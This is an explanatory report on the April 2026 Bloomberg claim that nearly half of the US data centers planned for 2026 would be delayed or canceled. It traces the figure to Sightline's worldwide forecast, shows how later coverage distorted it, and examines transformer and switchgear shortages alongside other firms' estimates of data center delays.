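# Bloomberg's April 2026 report that nearly half of US data centers planned for the year would be delayed or canceled

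## What Bloomberg reported and where the figure came from

On 1 April 2026, Bloomberg reported in a feature titled "America's AI Build-Out Hinges on Chinese Electrical Parts" that nearly half of the US data centers planned for 2026 would probably open late or not at all. It gave a shortage of electrical equipment, much of it imported, as a major reason. The numbers behind the claim came from Sightline Climate, a research firm that tracks energy and infrastructure projects and was renamed Currence in June 2026. Five weeks before the feature, Sightline had made a narrower forecast that 30 to 50% of the data center capacity due to open worldwide in 2026 would not open by the end of the year.

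Other outlets repeated Bloomberg's claim, often as if the delays and cancellations had already happened. By June the claim was common enough that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data center forecasts, published a rebuttal. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traced the claim to Bloomberg's feature and argued that most of the capacity in question never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026.

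### How the industry measures and builds data centers

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The industry measures its size by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, equal to 1,000 MW). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) equates 1 GW with the demand of about a million US homes. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, a site for OpenAI and Oracle, will draw 1.2 GW across eight buildings when complete, according to Transformer Technology's *Bloomberg* (2026), a trade magazine's summary of the April feature.

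This measure has two versions. IT power covers only the computers, while facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. If those extras came to a quarter of the computers' draw, a site with 800 MW of IT power would need 1 GW of facility power, and two researchers could publish different sizes for it without disagreeing. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research group tracks AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, uses IT power. Sightline published its totals in gigawatts without specifying which kind of power it meant.

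Hyperscalers and developers build most data centers. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, run very large data centers for their own services and their cloud customers. Developers build data centers and lease them to tenants that include hyperscalers, so a hyperscaler's expansion can include both data centers it builds and ones it leases. Developers range from established firms like QTS to newcomers that have never finished a data center.

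A data center project has to clear several stages before it can run a computer. The builder needs land, and often has to persuade the local authority to rezone it. The builder then needs building and environmental permits. The site also needs a grid connection, which involves studies, an agreement with the utility and physical works. This can take longer than everything else. The *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook*, from the property firm JLL, puts the average wait in the main markets at more than four years. Some builders install on-site power, usually to avoid that wait or to start up before it ends. Whatever the source of electricity, they must order transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, the breakers and switches that route power and cut it off in a fault. This equipment can also take years to arrive.

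Visible construction begins only after most of this is done. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026) cites a median of about 18 months from land clearing to completion, based on data from the energy data firm SynMax. The last step is to energize the building, which means connecting it to power and getting it ready to run computers. For a large site, this usually happens more than a year after the permits, according to Latitude Media (2026), a news outlet that covers energy. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that the whole process, from buying land to handing over a working data center, can take four years or more.

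Developers can announce a project at any point in this sequence. A hyperscaler may say nothing until the walls are up, while a newcomer may put out a press release before it has a utility agreement or a customer. Latitude Media reported that developers often announce several projects in parallel and then see which can get permits and power fastest. Some projects never get past the announcement. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* counted 387 projects announced in 2024, and another 149 from 2023, on which construction had still not begun. The pipeline, meaning everything announced or started but not finished, therefore includes both half-built halls and projects that exist only on paper, and a forecast about it depends heavily on how the forecaster sorts them.

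### Sightline's outlook of 24 February

Sightline keeps a database of large projects, using software to collect public information and analysts to interpret it. On 24 February 2026 it published the first of a planned series of quarterly outlooks. *Data center outlook*, by the Sightline analyst Olivia Wang (2026), reported 777 data centers of more than 50 MW announced since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. At least 16 GW of that, across roughly 140 projects, was due to open in 2026. About 5 GW of the 16 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW or so was in what Sightline calls the announced stage, with no visible construction progress.

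These numbers were worldwide. Wang does not stress this in the post, but Sightline Climate (2026) wrote of "global data center capacity" in a press release of 5 March, and Axios and Latitude Media described the forecast as worldwide when it came out.

The database had also grown very fast. In June 2025, Sightline Climate was tracking 294 projects with 73.6 GW of demand, of which a little over 8.9 GW was due to operate by the end of 2026. Eight months later, the total due in 2026 alone was 16 GW. At least 7 GW of the capacity planned for 2026 had therefore entered the database 18 months or less before the end of that year. Either developers had only just announced these projects or Sightline had only just found them. If they were newly announced, much of their capacity was already behind schedule at the announcement, given how long the stages above take.

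Checking on progress is hard too. QTS publishes the status of its projects on its website, Wang told Latitude Media, but this is unusual. Amazon, Meta, the developer Vantage and the Stargate partners do not share their timelines, so "no visible construction progress" partly reflects what outsiders can see.

The forecast was a judgment based on delays in 2025. Wang wrote that 26% of expected capacity slipped that year, and another 10% of projects moved back their opening dates without much notice. Given that record, she wrote, it "wouldn't be surprising" if 30 to 50% of the 2026 capacity came late. Her post gives no formula for getting from 26% to 30–50%. She told Latitude Media that she expected a worse year because developers had probably planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before the rush of AI demand and the shortages of labor and equipment, and even those had struggled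 to open on time. That is a sensible reason to expect more than 26%, but it doesn't establish how much more, and the top of her range is nearly double the 2025 rate.

The 2025 baseline is a little uncertain. OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) quotes two passages from Sightline's report, one giving 26% as a share of the 110 projects due in 2025 and the other as a share of expected capacity. The two shares would match only by coincidence, because data centers differ so much in size that one stalled campus can count as much as a dozen ordinary sites when the share is measured by capacity. The average project is about 245 MW across Sightline's whole database, but about 114 MW among those due in 2026. Projects with on-site or mixed power made up less than 10% of the database by number but nearly half of it by capacity.

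A bigger oddity in the forecast is that Sightline's own figures pointed to a larger shortfall. Wang gave typical build times of 12 to 18 months, and in late February only ten months of 2026 remained. Taken literally, that means none of the 11 GW without visible construction could open in time, and nearly 70% of the 16 GW would be late even if every site under construction finished on schedule. If only 30 to 50% were late, 8 to 11 GW would open during the year. With 5 GW under construction, the other 3 to 6 GW would have to come from projects with no visible construction. Sightline said in its report that the unstarted capacity could still open in time, but only with a dramatic acceleration, according to Axios. Perhaps the firm also suspected that some of those sites were further along than its database showed. Wang did not explain the gap in the post, so it is hard to say whether the range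 was cautious or just loosely tied to the construction data.

The forecast was also compatible with a record year. Nearly 6 GW had opened in 2025, itself a record, and Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat it. If half of the 16 GW planned for 2026 were delayed, 8 GW would still open, about a third more than the year before. Sightline was describing an industry in which construction was growing every year, but announcements were growing faster.

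Sightline named power constraints, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment as causes, and did not emphasize the equipment shortages over the other two.

### Bloomberg's feature of 1 April

Bloomberg's feature, which focused on electrical equipment, was not open to read, so the details here come from other outlets' reports of it. The fullest is Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026). According to that article, Bloomberg cited Sightline data showing that about 12 GW of capacity was due to open in the US in 2026, with only about a third of it under active construction. Bloomberg projected that close to half of the year's planned US builds would be delayed or canceled. It contrasted this with the more than $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend in 2026, and argued that transformers, switchgear and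 batteries were holding up that spending. Such equipment makes up less than 10% of the cost of a data center, but a site cannot open without it.

Bloomberg's reporters had talked to Sightline's analysts and to people in the industry. In *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) reports that Andrew Likens of Crusoe, the company developing the Abilene site, told Bloomberg that one late part can stop an entire project. Wilkins also gives Sightline's figures for later years: about 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027 was under construction, and work had begun on 4.5 GW of a further 37 GW with no firm completion date.

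The US figures are consistent with the worldwide ones. The US total of 12 GW is three quarters of the worldwide 16 GW. A third of 12 GW is 4 GW, which is most of the 5 GW that Sightline had found under construction and that Latitude Media had already described as mainly American. Bloomberg therefore had a proper basis for the 12 GW and for the third under construction, but it had less support for "nearly half." That figure does not follow from the construction figures, which would leave two thirds of the capacity unstarted. It is near the top of Sightline's 30–50% range, but that range was a forecast for the whole world, and Sightline presented 30% as just as likely as 50%. None of the reports of the feature includes a separate estimate for the US.

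### How the claim changed in retelling

Some of the distortion began before Bloomberg's report. Wang's forecast concerned capacity, but on the day it came out several outlets reported it as a share of projects. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) said 30 to 50% of data center projects faced delay, and Axios wrote of as many as half of the world's projects. Hiar (2026) did the same in *Data center construction delays grow* for E&E News. In fairness, Sightline's own report had switched between capacity and projects when it described 2025. By late April, the construction figure was also being reported as a share of projects. KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026), from a local station in Texas, said builders were breaking ground on only a third of the projects, where Bloomberg had reported a third of the gigawatts.

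The claim that projects would be canceled was also added early. Wang's post predicted that capacity would not come online before the end of the year, which covers a building that opens in January 2027 as well as one that never opens. Her headline, that half of the pipeline "may not materialize", was looser than her text, and Hiar wrote on 24 February that about a third of the year's data centers would be late or might never be built. Axios and Latitude Media both reported that Sightline had only nine canceled projects in its database at the time, a little over 1% of the 777. The true number was probably higher, since a developer has little reason to announce that it has given up, and Wang told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. That is a good reason to be suspicious of delayed projects, but nine known cancellations are still nowhere near half, and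 the phrase "delayed or canceled" doesn't distinguish how many projects were in each group.

Bloomberg applied the claim specifically to the US. After that, outlets began to mix the US and worldwide totals. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* gives the planned US capacity as a range of 12 to 16 GW, when 12 GW was the US total and 16 GW the worldwide total. Knuhtsen and colleagues also mixed the two in their rebuttal, comparing 5 GW under construction with the 12 GW due in the US, though the 5 GW was Sightline's worldwide figure.

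The most damaging change in later coverage was one of tense, which made a forecast read as something that had already happened. On 2 April, Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026) still said that nearly half of the year's projects were "expected to be" delayed or canceled. Tom's Hardware used "projected" in its article but "have been" in its headline. TechRadar's headline described nearly half of the planned data centers as "canceled or delayed", without "expected" or "projected", although its first paragraph called this only likely. Wilkins kept the future tense but made a stronger claim, writing that the projects not yet under construction could be canceled and likely would be. SemiAnalysis, which blames TechRadar, Tom's Hardware and The Register for the more extreme versions, notes that Bloomberg did not lead with the claim.

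| Date in 2026 | Source | Share of what | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Wang | Capacity due worldwide | "unlikely to come online before the end of the year" |
| 24 February | Axios | The world's projects | "could face delays" |
| 24 February | Hiar | Projects due in 2026 | Late until at least 2027, or never built |
| 2 April | Semafor | US projects | "expected to be delayed or canceled" |
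| Early April | Tom's Hardware (headline) | Planned US builds | "have been delayed or canceled" |
| 23 April | KSST Radio (headline) | Planned US data centers | "Delayed or Canceled" |

Other outlets changed the stated cause as well as the wording. Bloomberg had called equipment one major reason. An editorial in the Chinese newspaper Huanqiu Times, summarized in English in Chinascope's *Huanqiu Editorial*, gave the shortage of electrical components as the only reason and presented the delays as evidence of American dependence on China. TechRadar instead named the global chip shortage as a main cause, which is a different problem from a shortage of transformers.

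*Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026), published on the technology site TechSpot on 4 April, misstated the amount of announced capacity. It correctly gave 16 GW as due in 2026 and 5 GW as under construction, but said that "another 16 GW" was in the announced stage. The correct figure was 11 GW, which was part of the 16 GW due in 2026. The article also presented the totals as American and said that only about half of recent projects were meeting their completion targets, though Sightline had found 26% of capacity slipping in 2025.

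Four days later, webhosting.today's *Up to half of US data centers planned for 2026* (2026) included the extra 16 GW and stated that Sightline had published its outlook in early April. AllMind AI's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (2026), a summary published on a market news site under TechSpot's headline, added the two figures together to get about 32 GW, with 5 GW under construction. A copying mistake had lowered the share under construction from 31% to 16%. By this point, most outlets were relying on each other's reports. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026), also published on 8 April, quotes a Futurism article about Bloomberg's report on the Sightline data.

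In June the firm made a new and much stronger claim. In *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, the founders' letter announcing the name Currence, Zou and Taylor wrote that by the company's own analysis roughly half of announced US capacity would never get built. This claim covers capacity announced for any year, whereas the February forecast concerned delays to a single year's openings. Both could be true, or only one, so the June claim does not confirm the April headlines, although both give a figure of about half for the US.

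On 27 July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, described a "recent" Currence outlook for the trade publication Network World. Every number in it was from February: the 777 projects, the 190 GW, the 16 GW due and the 5 GW under construction. Patrizio's wording was closer to Wang's than most of what had appeared in April, since Patrizio wrote about capacity and used "could be delayed" in the headline. But the year was more than half over, and a winter count of building sites could no longer describe what was under construction.

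The figure appeared again on 20 October in KRDO's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026), a syndicated story on a Colorado television station's website, under a headline about why nearly half of "all planned projects" are delayed or canceled. The figure was also no longer limited to one year. ProLift, a company that moves and installs heavy industrial equipment, wrote the story, which also ran on Boston 25 News's site. ProLift cited "industry research" for the finding that 30 to 50% of 16 GW of US capacity faced severe delays or cancellation. It did not date the research, which was eight months old, or say how much capacity had opened in the meantime.

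## The view that electrical equipment is holding the build back

Bloomberg's explanation for the delays could be right even if "nearly half" is wrong. In this view, American builders have the money and the chips but can't get enough of the equipment that carries electricity from the grid to the computers. Benjamin Boucher, an analyst at the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, told Bloomberg that US factories make too little of this equipment and that buyers have to look abroad for it, according to GlobeSt's *Data centers stall as US China trade tensions deepen* (2026).

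### From the transmission line to the rack

A large data center usually draws its power from a high-voltage transmission line. Grids use high voltages to reduce the heat lost in the wires, which rises with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, a line can deliver the same power with a tenth of the current and lose a hundredth as much heat. Servers can't run on hundreds of thousands of volts, so the voltage has to be lowered in steps.

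The first drop in voltage happens at a substation, a fenced yard on or near the site. The line enters a large transformer through bushings, insulated fittings that let a live conductor pass safely through the grounded metal case. Inside, two sets of copper windings share a steel core, and the ratio of their turns sets the ratio of the voltages. A tap changer adjusts the turns ratio slightly when the grid's voltage drifts. The industry calls a unit of this size a power transformer. Without one, the site can't use the grid's power even if a live line has reached it.

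Switchgear sits on both sides of the transformer. Its breakers cut the current within a fraction of a second of a short circuit, and its switches let crews shut off one section for repairs while the rest keeps running. Without switchgear, a single fault could destroy the transformer or start a fire, and no utility would connect the site.

Cables then carry the power around the campus at medium voltage, usually between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of volts. Smaller transformers beside each building step this down to a few hundred. Many of these are three-phase pad-mount transformers, which are steel cabinets on concrete slabs. In the Wood Mackenzie article *Transformer troubles*, Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske class them as distribution transformers, the lower-voltage group that makes up nearly 98% of US transformer demand by number of units.

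Inside the building, the power passes through uninterruptible power supplies, whose batteries keep the computers running through short outages (Saxena, 2026, *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*). Generators take over in longer outages. The batteries are the only item on this route that a data center could physically run without, but a brief dip in the supply could then crash every server in the hall, and few customers would accept that. Cables and metal bars carry the power from the uninterruptible power supplies to the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers.

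### Why a small share of the cost can stop a project

All of this equipment costs less than a tenth as much as the data center, but the power has to pass through nearly every piece of it. Bazilian and Baker's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* (November 2025) described two new data centers in Silicon Valley that were complete but idle because the equipment needed to supply them with electricity was missing.

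Andrew Likens of Crusoe told Bloomberg that lead times for this equipment can "make or break a project", as Wilkins reports. A single late part can delay a site even when every supplier is reliable. Suppose a site needs five kinds of equipment and each has a 90% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others. The chance that all five arrive on time is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the site would be late about four times in ten. Likens is a more useful witness than most people who talk about this shortage, because Crusoe buys the equipment, while many of the others sell it.

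If electrical equipment makes up 10% of a project's cost, paying 50% more for it adds only 5% to the total. A data center developer can afford that increase much more easily than a utility or a solar farm can. But a higher bid only moves the buyer up the queue, without increasing the number of transformers the factory makes.

### How long the waits are

Bloomberg's main comparison, which Tom's Hardware traces to Sightline, is that a high-power transformer took 24 to 30 months to arrive before 2020 and can now take as long as five years. This compares a typical wait with a worst case. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), a study done with the trade group American Clean Power, found an average wait of 128 weeks for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025, ten weeks shorter than in the first. That is a little over 29 months, within Bloomberg's range for the years before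 2020. If both figures are right, the average wait had hardly changed.

It's more likely that Bloomberg's starting point is too high. Chopra's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, also for Wood Mackenzie, gave an average wait of about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Bloomberg's own research arm, BloombergNEF, found that waits for large transformers more than doubled after 2019, according to pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026). So the typical wait grew from roughly one year to two and a half.

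Some buyers wait much longer than the average. pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reported in May that analysts at the consultancy PwC put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. A five-year wait is believable for the largest or most unusual units, but it's a poor guide to the wait at an ordinary data center.

The shortage of smaller transformers was more severe but has since eased somewhat. The Department of Energy found that waits, particularly for distribution transformers, rose from 3–6 months in 2019 to 12–30 months in 2023. By mid-2025, waits for three-phase pad-mounted transformers averaged 46 weeks in Wood Mackenzie's survey, up from 30 weeks one quarter earlier. A builder who had planned around the earlier figure could have received them about four months late.

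The same survey put the average wait for switchgear at 44 weeks. In August 2026, Adra, Geyer and Dahl wrote in *Data Center Risks Include Schedules, Supply Chain, Labor* that transformers, switchgear, generators and specialized cooling equipment can each take more than 24 months. This again compares an average with an upper figure, so it doesn't show that switchgear waits doubled in a year. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who reject Bloomberg's conclusion, said in June that conditions had stabilized somewhat but that most critical items still took over a year.

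The evidence on breakers is mostly about price. They cost 47% more in 2025 than in 2021, and medium-voltage switchgear cost 50% more, according to Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. These increases are consistent with a shortage, but more expensive copper and steel would also raise prices. The evidence is weakest for batteries. Tom's Hardware's account of Bloomberg's feature lists them among the scarce components and gives China's share of US imports, but no waiting time.

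### The transformer shortfall

Wood Mackenzie estimated in August 2025 that US supply would fall 30% short of demand for power transformers that year and 10% short for distribution transformers, Power Magazine reports. Thomas and colleagues also give 30% for power transformers, but only 6% for distribution transformers. *Making the connection* puts demand for power transformers 39% above the available supply. That means 39 of every 139 units demanded go unmet, a shortfall of about 28%, which is close to the 30% estimate.

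The same study shows demand exceeding supply by 36% for high-voltage switchgear and 30% for medium-voltage breakers. These figures are less reliable because a headline on another page of the study describes breakers and switchgear as being in "significant market surplus", while the text below it refers to an ongoing deficit.

A 30% national shortfall of transformers also doesn't mean that 30% of data centers lack one. Utilities replacing old units, solar and wind farms, and new factories all compete for the same production, and demand since 2019 has grown fastest for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. Data centers can outbid many of these buyers, so a 30% shortfall could delay many solar farms but relatively few data centers.

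Wood Mackenzie's forecast by transformer type is more worrying for data centers than the total. The firm expects the annual shortage of power transformers to shrink from about 7,400 units in 2025 to 1,100 in 2030, as factories expand and fewer wind and solar projects go ahead. But it expects the shortage of three-phase pad-mounted transformers, the kind that stands beside a data hall, to grow from about 27,500 units to 43,700.

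Power Magazine reports that some brokers deny there is a real shortage and blame the way utilities and developers buy equipment. Brokers have a reason to say this, because they earn money by finding equipment that others have missed. Still, average waits can be long even when suppliers that most buyers never consider have spare units.

### Why manufacturers add capacity slowly

Transformer makers have held back from building new factories despite high prices and full order books, partly because demand for grid equipment was flat for about a decade before the boom and some plants closed. Eva Gonzalez Isla of BloombergNEF told pv magazine that manufacturers now fear another short-lived wave of demand. *Electric grid transformer delays show no sign of easing* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes Andreas Schierenbeck, chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the largest maker, as saying, "Nobody wants to overinvest."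 The company adds transformer capacity only when customers have committed to buying the output.

A company that does decide to expand then has to wait for factory equipment. Bruno Melles, who runs Hitachi Energy's transformer business, told pv magazine that specialized machinery can take two to four years to procure. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that a whole expansion takes two to three years.

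A shortage of skilled labor also limits transformer production. Large transformers are often designed for a single project, and workers need training to wind and assemble them. Thomas and colleagues report that manufacturers cite the lack of skilled technical workers as a key reason for not raising output. Copper windings are another possible bottleneck, because few suppliers can make wire to the narrow specifications. Standard designs would help, and Schierenbeck says technology companies are showing a willingness to accept them.

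A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which magnetizes easily in one direction and wastes less energy as heat. AK Steel is the only US producer, so many transformer makers buy the steel or partly finished cores abroad.

Some transformer components also have long lead times. Bahadir Basdere, chief executive of the bushing maker Trench Group, said in Power Magazine's *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (2026) that bushings can take up to two years, and that insulators are the main constraint on producing them. Knuhtsen and colleagues report quotes of three to five years for the bushings on tap changers made by Reinhausen, a German supplier. Even a factory with enough workers and steel can't ship a transformer without its bushings. Likens's point about data centers therefore applies to transformers too, which is partly why spending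 on assembly plants alone shortens the waits so slowly.

### When a builder has to place the order

Long waits for equipment don't delay a site if the builder orders early enough. Suppose a building takes 18 months to construct and its transformer takes 36 months to arrive. If work starts on 1 June 2025, the building is ready on 1 December 2026. To have the transformer by then, the builder must order it by 1 December 2023, 18 months before work starts. If the builder orders it when work starts, the transformer arrives on 1 June 2028, and the finished building stands without power for 18 months.

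More generally, if the equipment takes *L* months, construction takes *B* months and the builder orders *h* months before groundbreaking, the site is *L* − *B* − *h* months late. A result of zero or less means that the equipment arrives in time. The same building gives very different answers for the waits above:

| Equipment and wait | Latest order date for 1 December 2026 | Delay if ordered at groundbreaking |
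|---|---|---|
| Switchgear, 44 weeks | Late January 2026 | None |
| Switchgear, 24 months | 1 December 2024 | 6 months |
| Power transformer, 128 weeks | Mid-June 2024 | About 11 months |
| Power transformer, 36 months | 1 December 2023 | 18 months |
| Power transformer, 60 months | 1 December 2021 | 42 months |

These dates are slightly optimistic because they allow no time between a transformer's arrival and its first day of operation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America’s Grid* notes that a high-voltage unit needs special rail cars or trucks to move it, skilled crews to install it and weeks of testing.

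At least 7 GW of the 16 GW that Sightline listed worldwide for 2026 entered its database after June 2025. Any developer who ordered a power transformer for one of those projects only then would, at the average wait, receive it in late 2027, too late for a 2026 opening.

Sometimes a utility orders the equipment instead of the data center company. In November 2025 the South Korean manufacturer LS Electric announced a $312 million contract to supply transformers for a large new data center in the southeastern US between 2027 and 2029. The customer was a utility, according to Kitco's *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026). If those transformers came late, the developer would probably report a delay in its grid connection. This makes it hard to separate equipment from other causes of delay, and a count based on developers' own explanations could understate the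 equipment problem.

### Who can order early

One objection is that experienced builders already know about long equipment waits. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that hyperscalers now secure transformers and switchgear while they are still scoping a project. Meta has gone further up the supply chain and signed an agreement with Trench for bushings. pv magazine reports that some firms pay a premium for factory slots before they have settled on a site. These companies have mostly solved the problem of planning for a three-year wait, and the table's last column doesn't describe them.

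Defenders of the equipment view can reply that early buyers lengthen the queue for everyone else. Knuhtsen and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers allocate slots largely through prepayment, which shuts out companies with less capital. They have heard that deposits of 10 to 15% are now standard for on-site power systems. A newcomer may be unable to raise that much before it has a tenant, and may struggle to sign a tenant without a believable delivery date. Schierenbeck said customers who still buy one order at a time will "have to be lucky to get a slot".

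This reply supports a narrower claim than Bloomberg's. It explains how a shortage could hold back smaller developers while Amazon or Meta builds on schedule, and it fits a market in which spending and delays rise together. But many of the newcomers also lack financing or the studies for a grid connection, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Those sites could not yet use a transformer if they had one. The equipment view is most convincing for developers that have land, permits, a customer and a power agreement but are still waiting for a part. Sightline's totals and Wood Mackenzie's shortfall don't show how many of those there are.

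## The view that a third to a half of announced capacity will be late, whatever the cause

A forecaster can estimate how much capacity will be late by comparing developers' announced opening dates with their progress so far, without knowing how many sites are waiting for a transformer. Several banks and research firms did this in 2026, mostly with data other than Sightline's, and many of their published figures fell between a third and a half. A defender of Bloomberg's "nearly half" can argue that this agreement is not a coincidence.

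There are also good reasons to expect a large shortfall in any year, even if transformers were plentiful. Developers tend to pursue several sites at once, as Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) also describes. Ansar, Lezak and Wolf (2026), in *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout*, a white paper from Oxford's Smith School and the financial firm Marex, add that a place in the queue for a grid connection is cheap. They also suspect that some companies announce huge plans to reassure investors or intimidate rivals, and that even sincere developers set optimistic dates.

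### Capacity due in 2026

SynMax, the energy data firm that was the source of the 18-month construction time given earlier, has the most direct physical evidence. It found that nearly 40% of US projects due for completion in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late. The Financial Times reported the finding on 17 April, according to Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026), a summary on an investment news site. SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations in satellite images, then checks them against permits, public statements and interviews on the ground, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

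According to SynMax's June post, *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), the firm judges whether a project is late against the opening date that a company has given investors or the one tracked by its partner IIR Energy. This is a better test than reading press releases, but it works best early in construction, because satellite images can show that a site has no foundations but may not show that a finished shell still needs months of electrical work. The 40% is also a share of projects, and neither account of the article gives the number of projects or their capacity.

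SynMax's three-month allowance makes its figure hard to compare with Sightline's. The two firms could publish different shares even if they agreed on when every data center was due and when it would open. SynMax would count a site due in February 2026 that opens in July as late, but the site would not add to Sightline's 30–50% because it still opens within the year. A site due in December that opens the following February would miss Sightline's deadline but fall within SynMax's allowance.

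Goldman researchers Hongcen Wei, Daan Struyven and Samantha Dart based their forecast on how often data centers had opened on time. They used schedules for individual sites from the data firm Aterio, which draws on company announcements, permits and satellite images. Historically, about 72% of the data centers scheduled to open within the next four quarters did so on time. On 20 May the researchers forecast that about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the coming year would open on time, and roughly 50% of that scheduled over two years.

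Yet they also expected much more new US capacity in 2026 than in 2025, 13.6 GW against 8.5 GW. The 13.6 GW is almost certainly what they thought would open after delays, although Goldman's article describes it as "scheduled". In the first quarter, 2.2 GW had opened, and the researchers expected another 11.5 GW by December after allowing for delays, which makes 13.7 GW in total. If 11.5 GW was about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the rest of the year, developers had scheduled about 19 GW for those nine months.

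Later coverage dropped the words "on time". In October The Week's *Data centers* reported that Goldman thought only half of planned capacity might be completed in the near term, which could mean that the other half would never open. By then Goldman had revised its forecasts for total US capacity. CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* reports that on 4 October Goldman raised its forecast for the end of 2026 by 5 GW, to 64 GW, and cut its forecast for the end of 2027 by 5 GW, to 90 GW. Some of the 2026 increase could come from a better count of existing data centers rather than faster construction. Together, the two changes lower expected growth in 2027 from about 36 GW to 26 GW.

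The investment bank Jefferies used a simpler method to reach one half. In June it found that 12 GW of the 24 GW due in 2026 was under construction. It warned that duplicate requests inflated the totals, and considered 15 to 20 GW a year credible for 2027 and 2028. A site under construction in June can still fail to open by the end of December, so half is closer to an upper limit on the capacity that would open in 2026 than a forecast.

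Jefferies' figures, like Sightline's, are compatible with a record year. The bank estimated that 8.9 GW became operational in 2025, according to BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*. Opening all 12 GW under construction would exceed that by about a third.

### Two opposite versions of the Oxford–Marex figure

The Smith School announced its white paper on 28 April in a press release, Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026). In the paper, dated 22 April, however, Ansar and colleagues conclude that only 35–50% of announced capacity is starting up on its original timeline, which would make 50–65% late. They also advise planners to consider scenarios in which 40–60% arrives two to three years late.

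None of these follows from the paper's main data table, which compares expected and delivered capacity in four sets of regional figures, mostly for 2024. The share delivered ranges from 38% in Asia-Pacific to 70% in one of the two European comparisons, and is 58% in North America.

The comparisons are also weak tests of lateness. The North American comparison divides the roughly 1.7 GW added in 2024 by more than 3 GW of construction activity. Large sites take well over a year to build, so much of what is under construction in any year is not due to open that year. The Asia-Pacific comparison spreads forecast growth to 2030 evenly over the years and compares 2024 with one year's share. If growth is accelerating, 2024 would fall short of that share even if every project were on schedule. Another comparison covers only the first three quarters of its year.

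For 2026, the paper cites Sightline's estimate that half of the world's projects may face delays, so it can't count as independent support for that estimate. Marex, which serves clients in commodity and financial markets, funded the research programme and employs Wolf, one of the paper's three authors. The paper is much more useful for its account of why announcements run ahead of construction than for its percentage.

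### Capacity due in 2027

SynMax also estimated in April that work had not begun on more than 60% of the projects due in 2027. JPMorgan reported a similar figure in May, but for capacity rather than projects. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *America’s Data-Center Build-Out Is Falling Way Behind Schedule* reports that more than 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction and that another 7% was officially delayed. CRE Daily's *Google’s $85B Data Center Play Highlights Power Hurdles* gives the same 60% but describes the 7% as the share moving forward as planned. The two accounts of the 7% contradict each other, so that figure is best ignored. JPMorgan may also have used SynMax's data, in which case its 60% would not be independent confirmation. Sightline's numbers imply that about 71% of the capacity planned for 2027 had not been started.

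An unstarted project isn't necessarily late. At SynMax's 18-month median, a project due in December 2027 could start in June 2026 and still finish on time. A site due in March 2027 with no construction in April 2026 is much more likely to be late. A single figure for all unstarted projects due in 2027 combines both cases.

In June, SynMax reported that half of the projects companies had originally promised for the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, while many of those promised for the last quarter of 2027 had not done so at the same point before their deadline. This is stronger evidence of trouble in 2027 than the 60%, because it compares projects at the same distance from their deadlines. In the same post, SynMax said that roughly 4.5 GW had moved to late 2027 and that several projects due sooner were running ahead of public expectations.

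### The share of the whole pipeline

Bernstein, a research and brokerage firm, asked how much of the pipeline would ever exist. Its analysts, led by Madison Rezaei, put 8,858 North American projects through a credibility model. The fullest account is in Chinese, from the news site Guancha: 观察者网's *美国近70%的数据中心计划是造假？* (2026), whose headline asks whether nearly 70% of US data center plans are fake. The projects added up to 586 GW, including sites under construction and land that companies were holding for later. Bernstein then removed capacity for four reasons:

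| Reason for doubt | Capacity removed |
|---|---|
| Early stage of development | 198 GW |
| Quality of the tenant | 113 GW |
| Developer's track record | 48 GW |
| State regulation | 28 GW |

That left 199 GW, or 34%, which Bernstein considered credible. Other outlets rounded this to 35%. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) gives the figure as a share of capacity, not of facilities.

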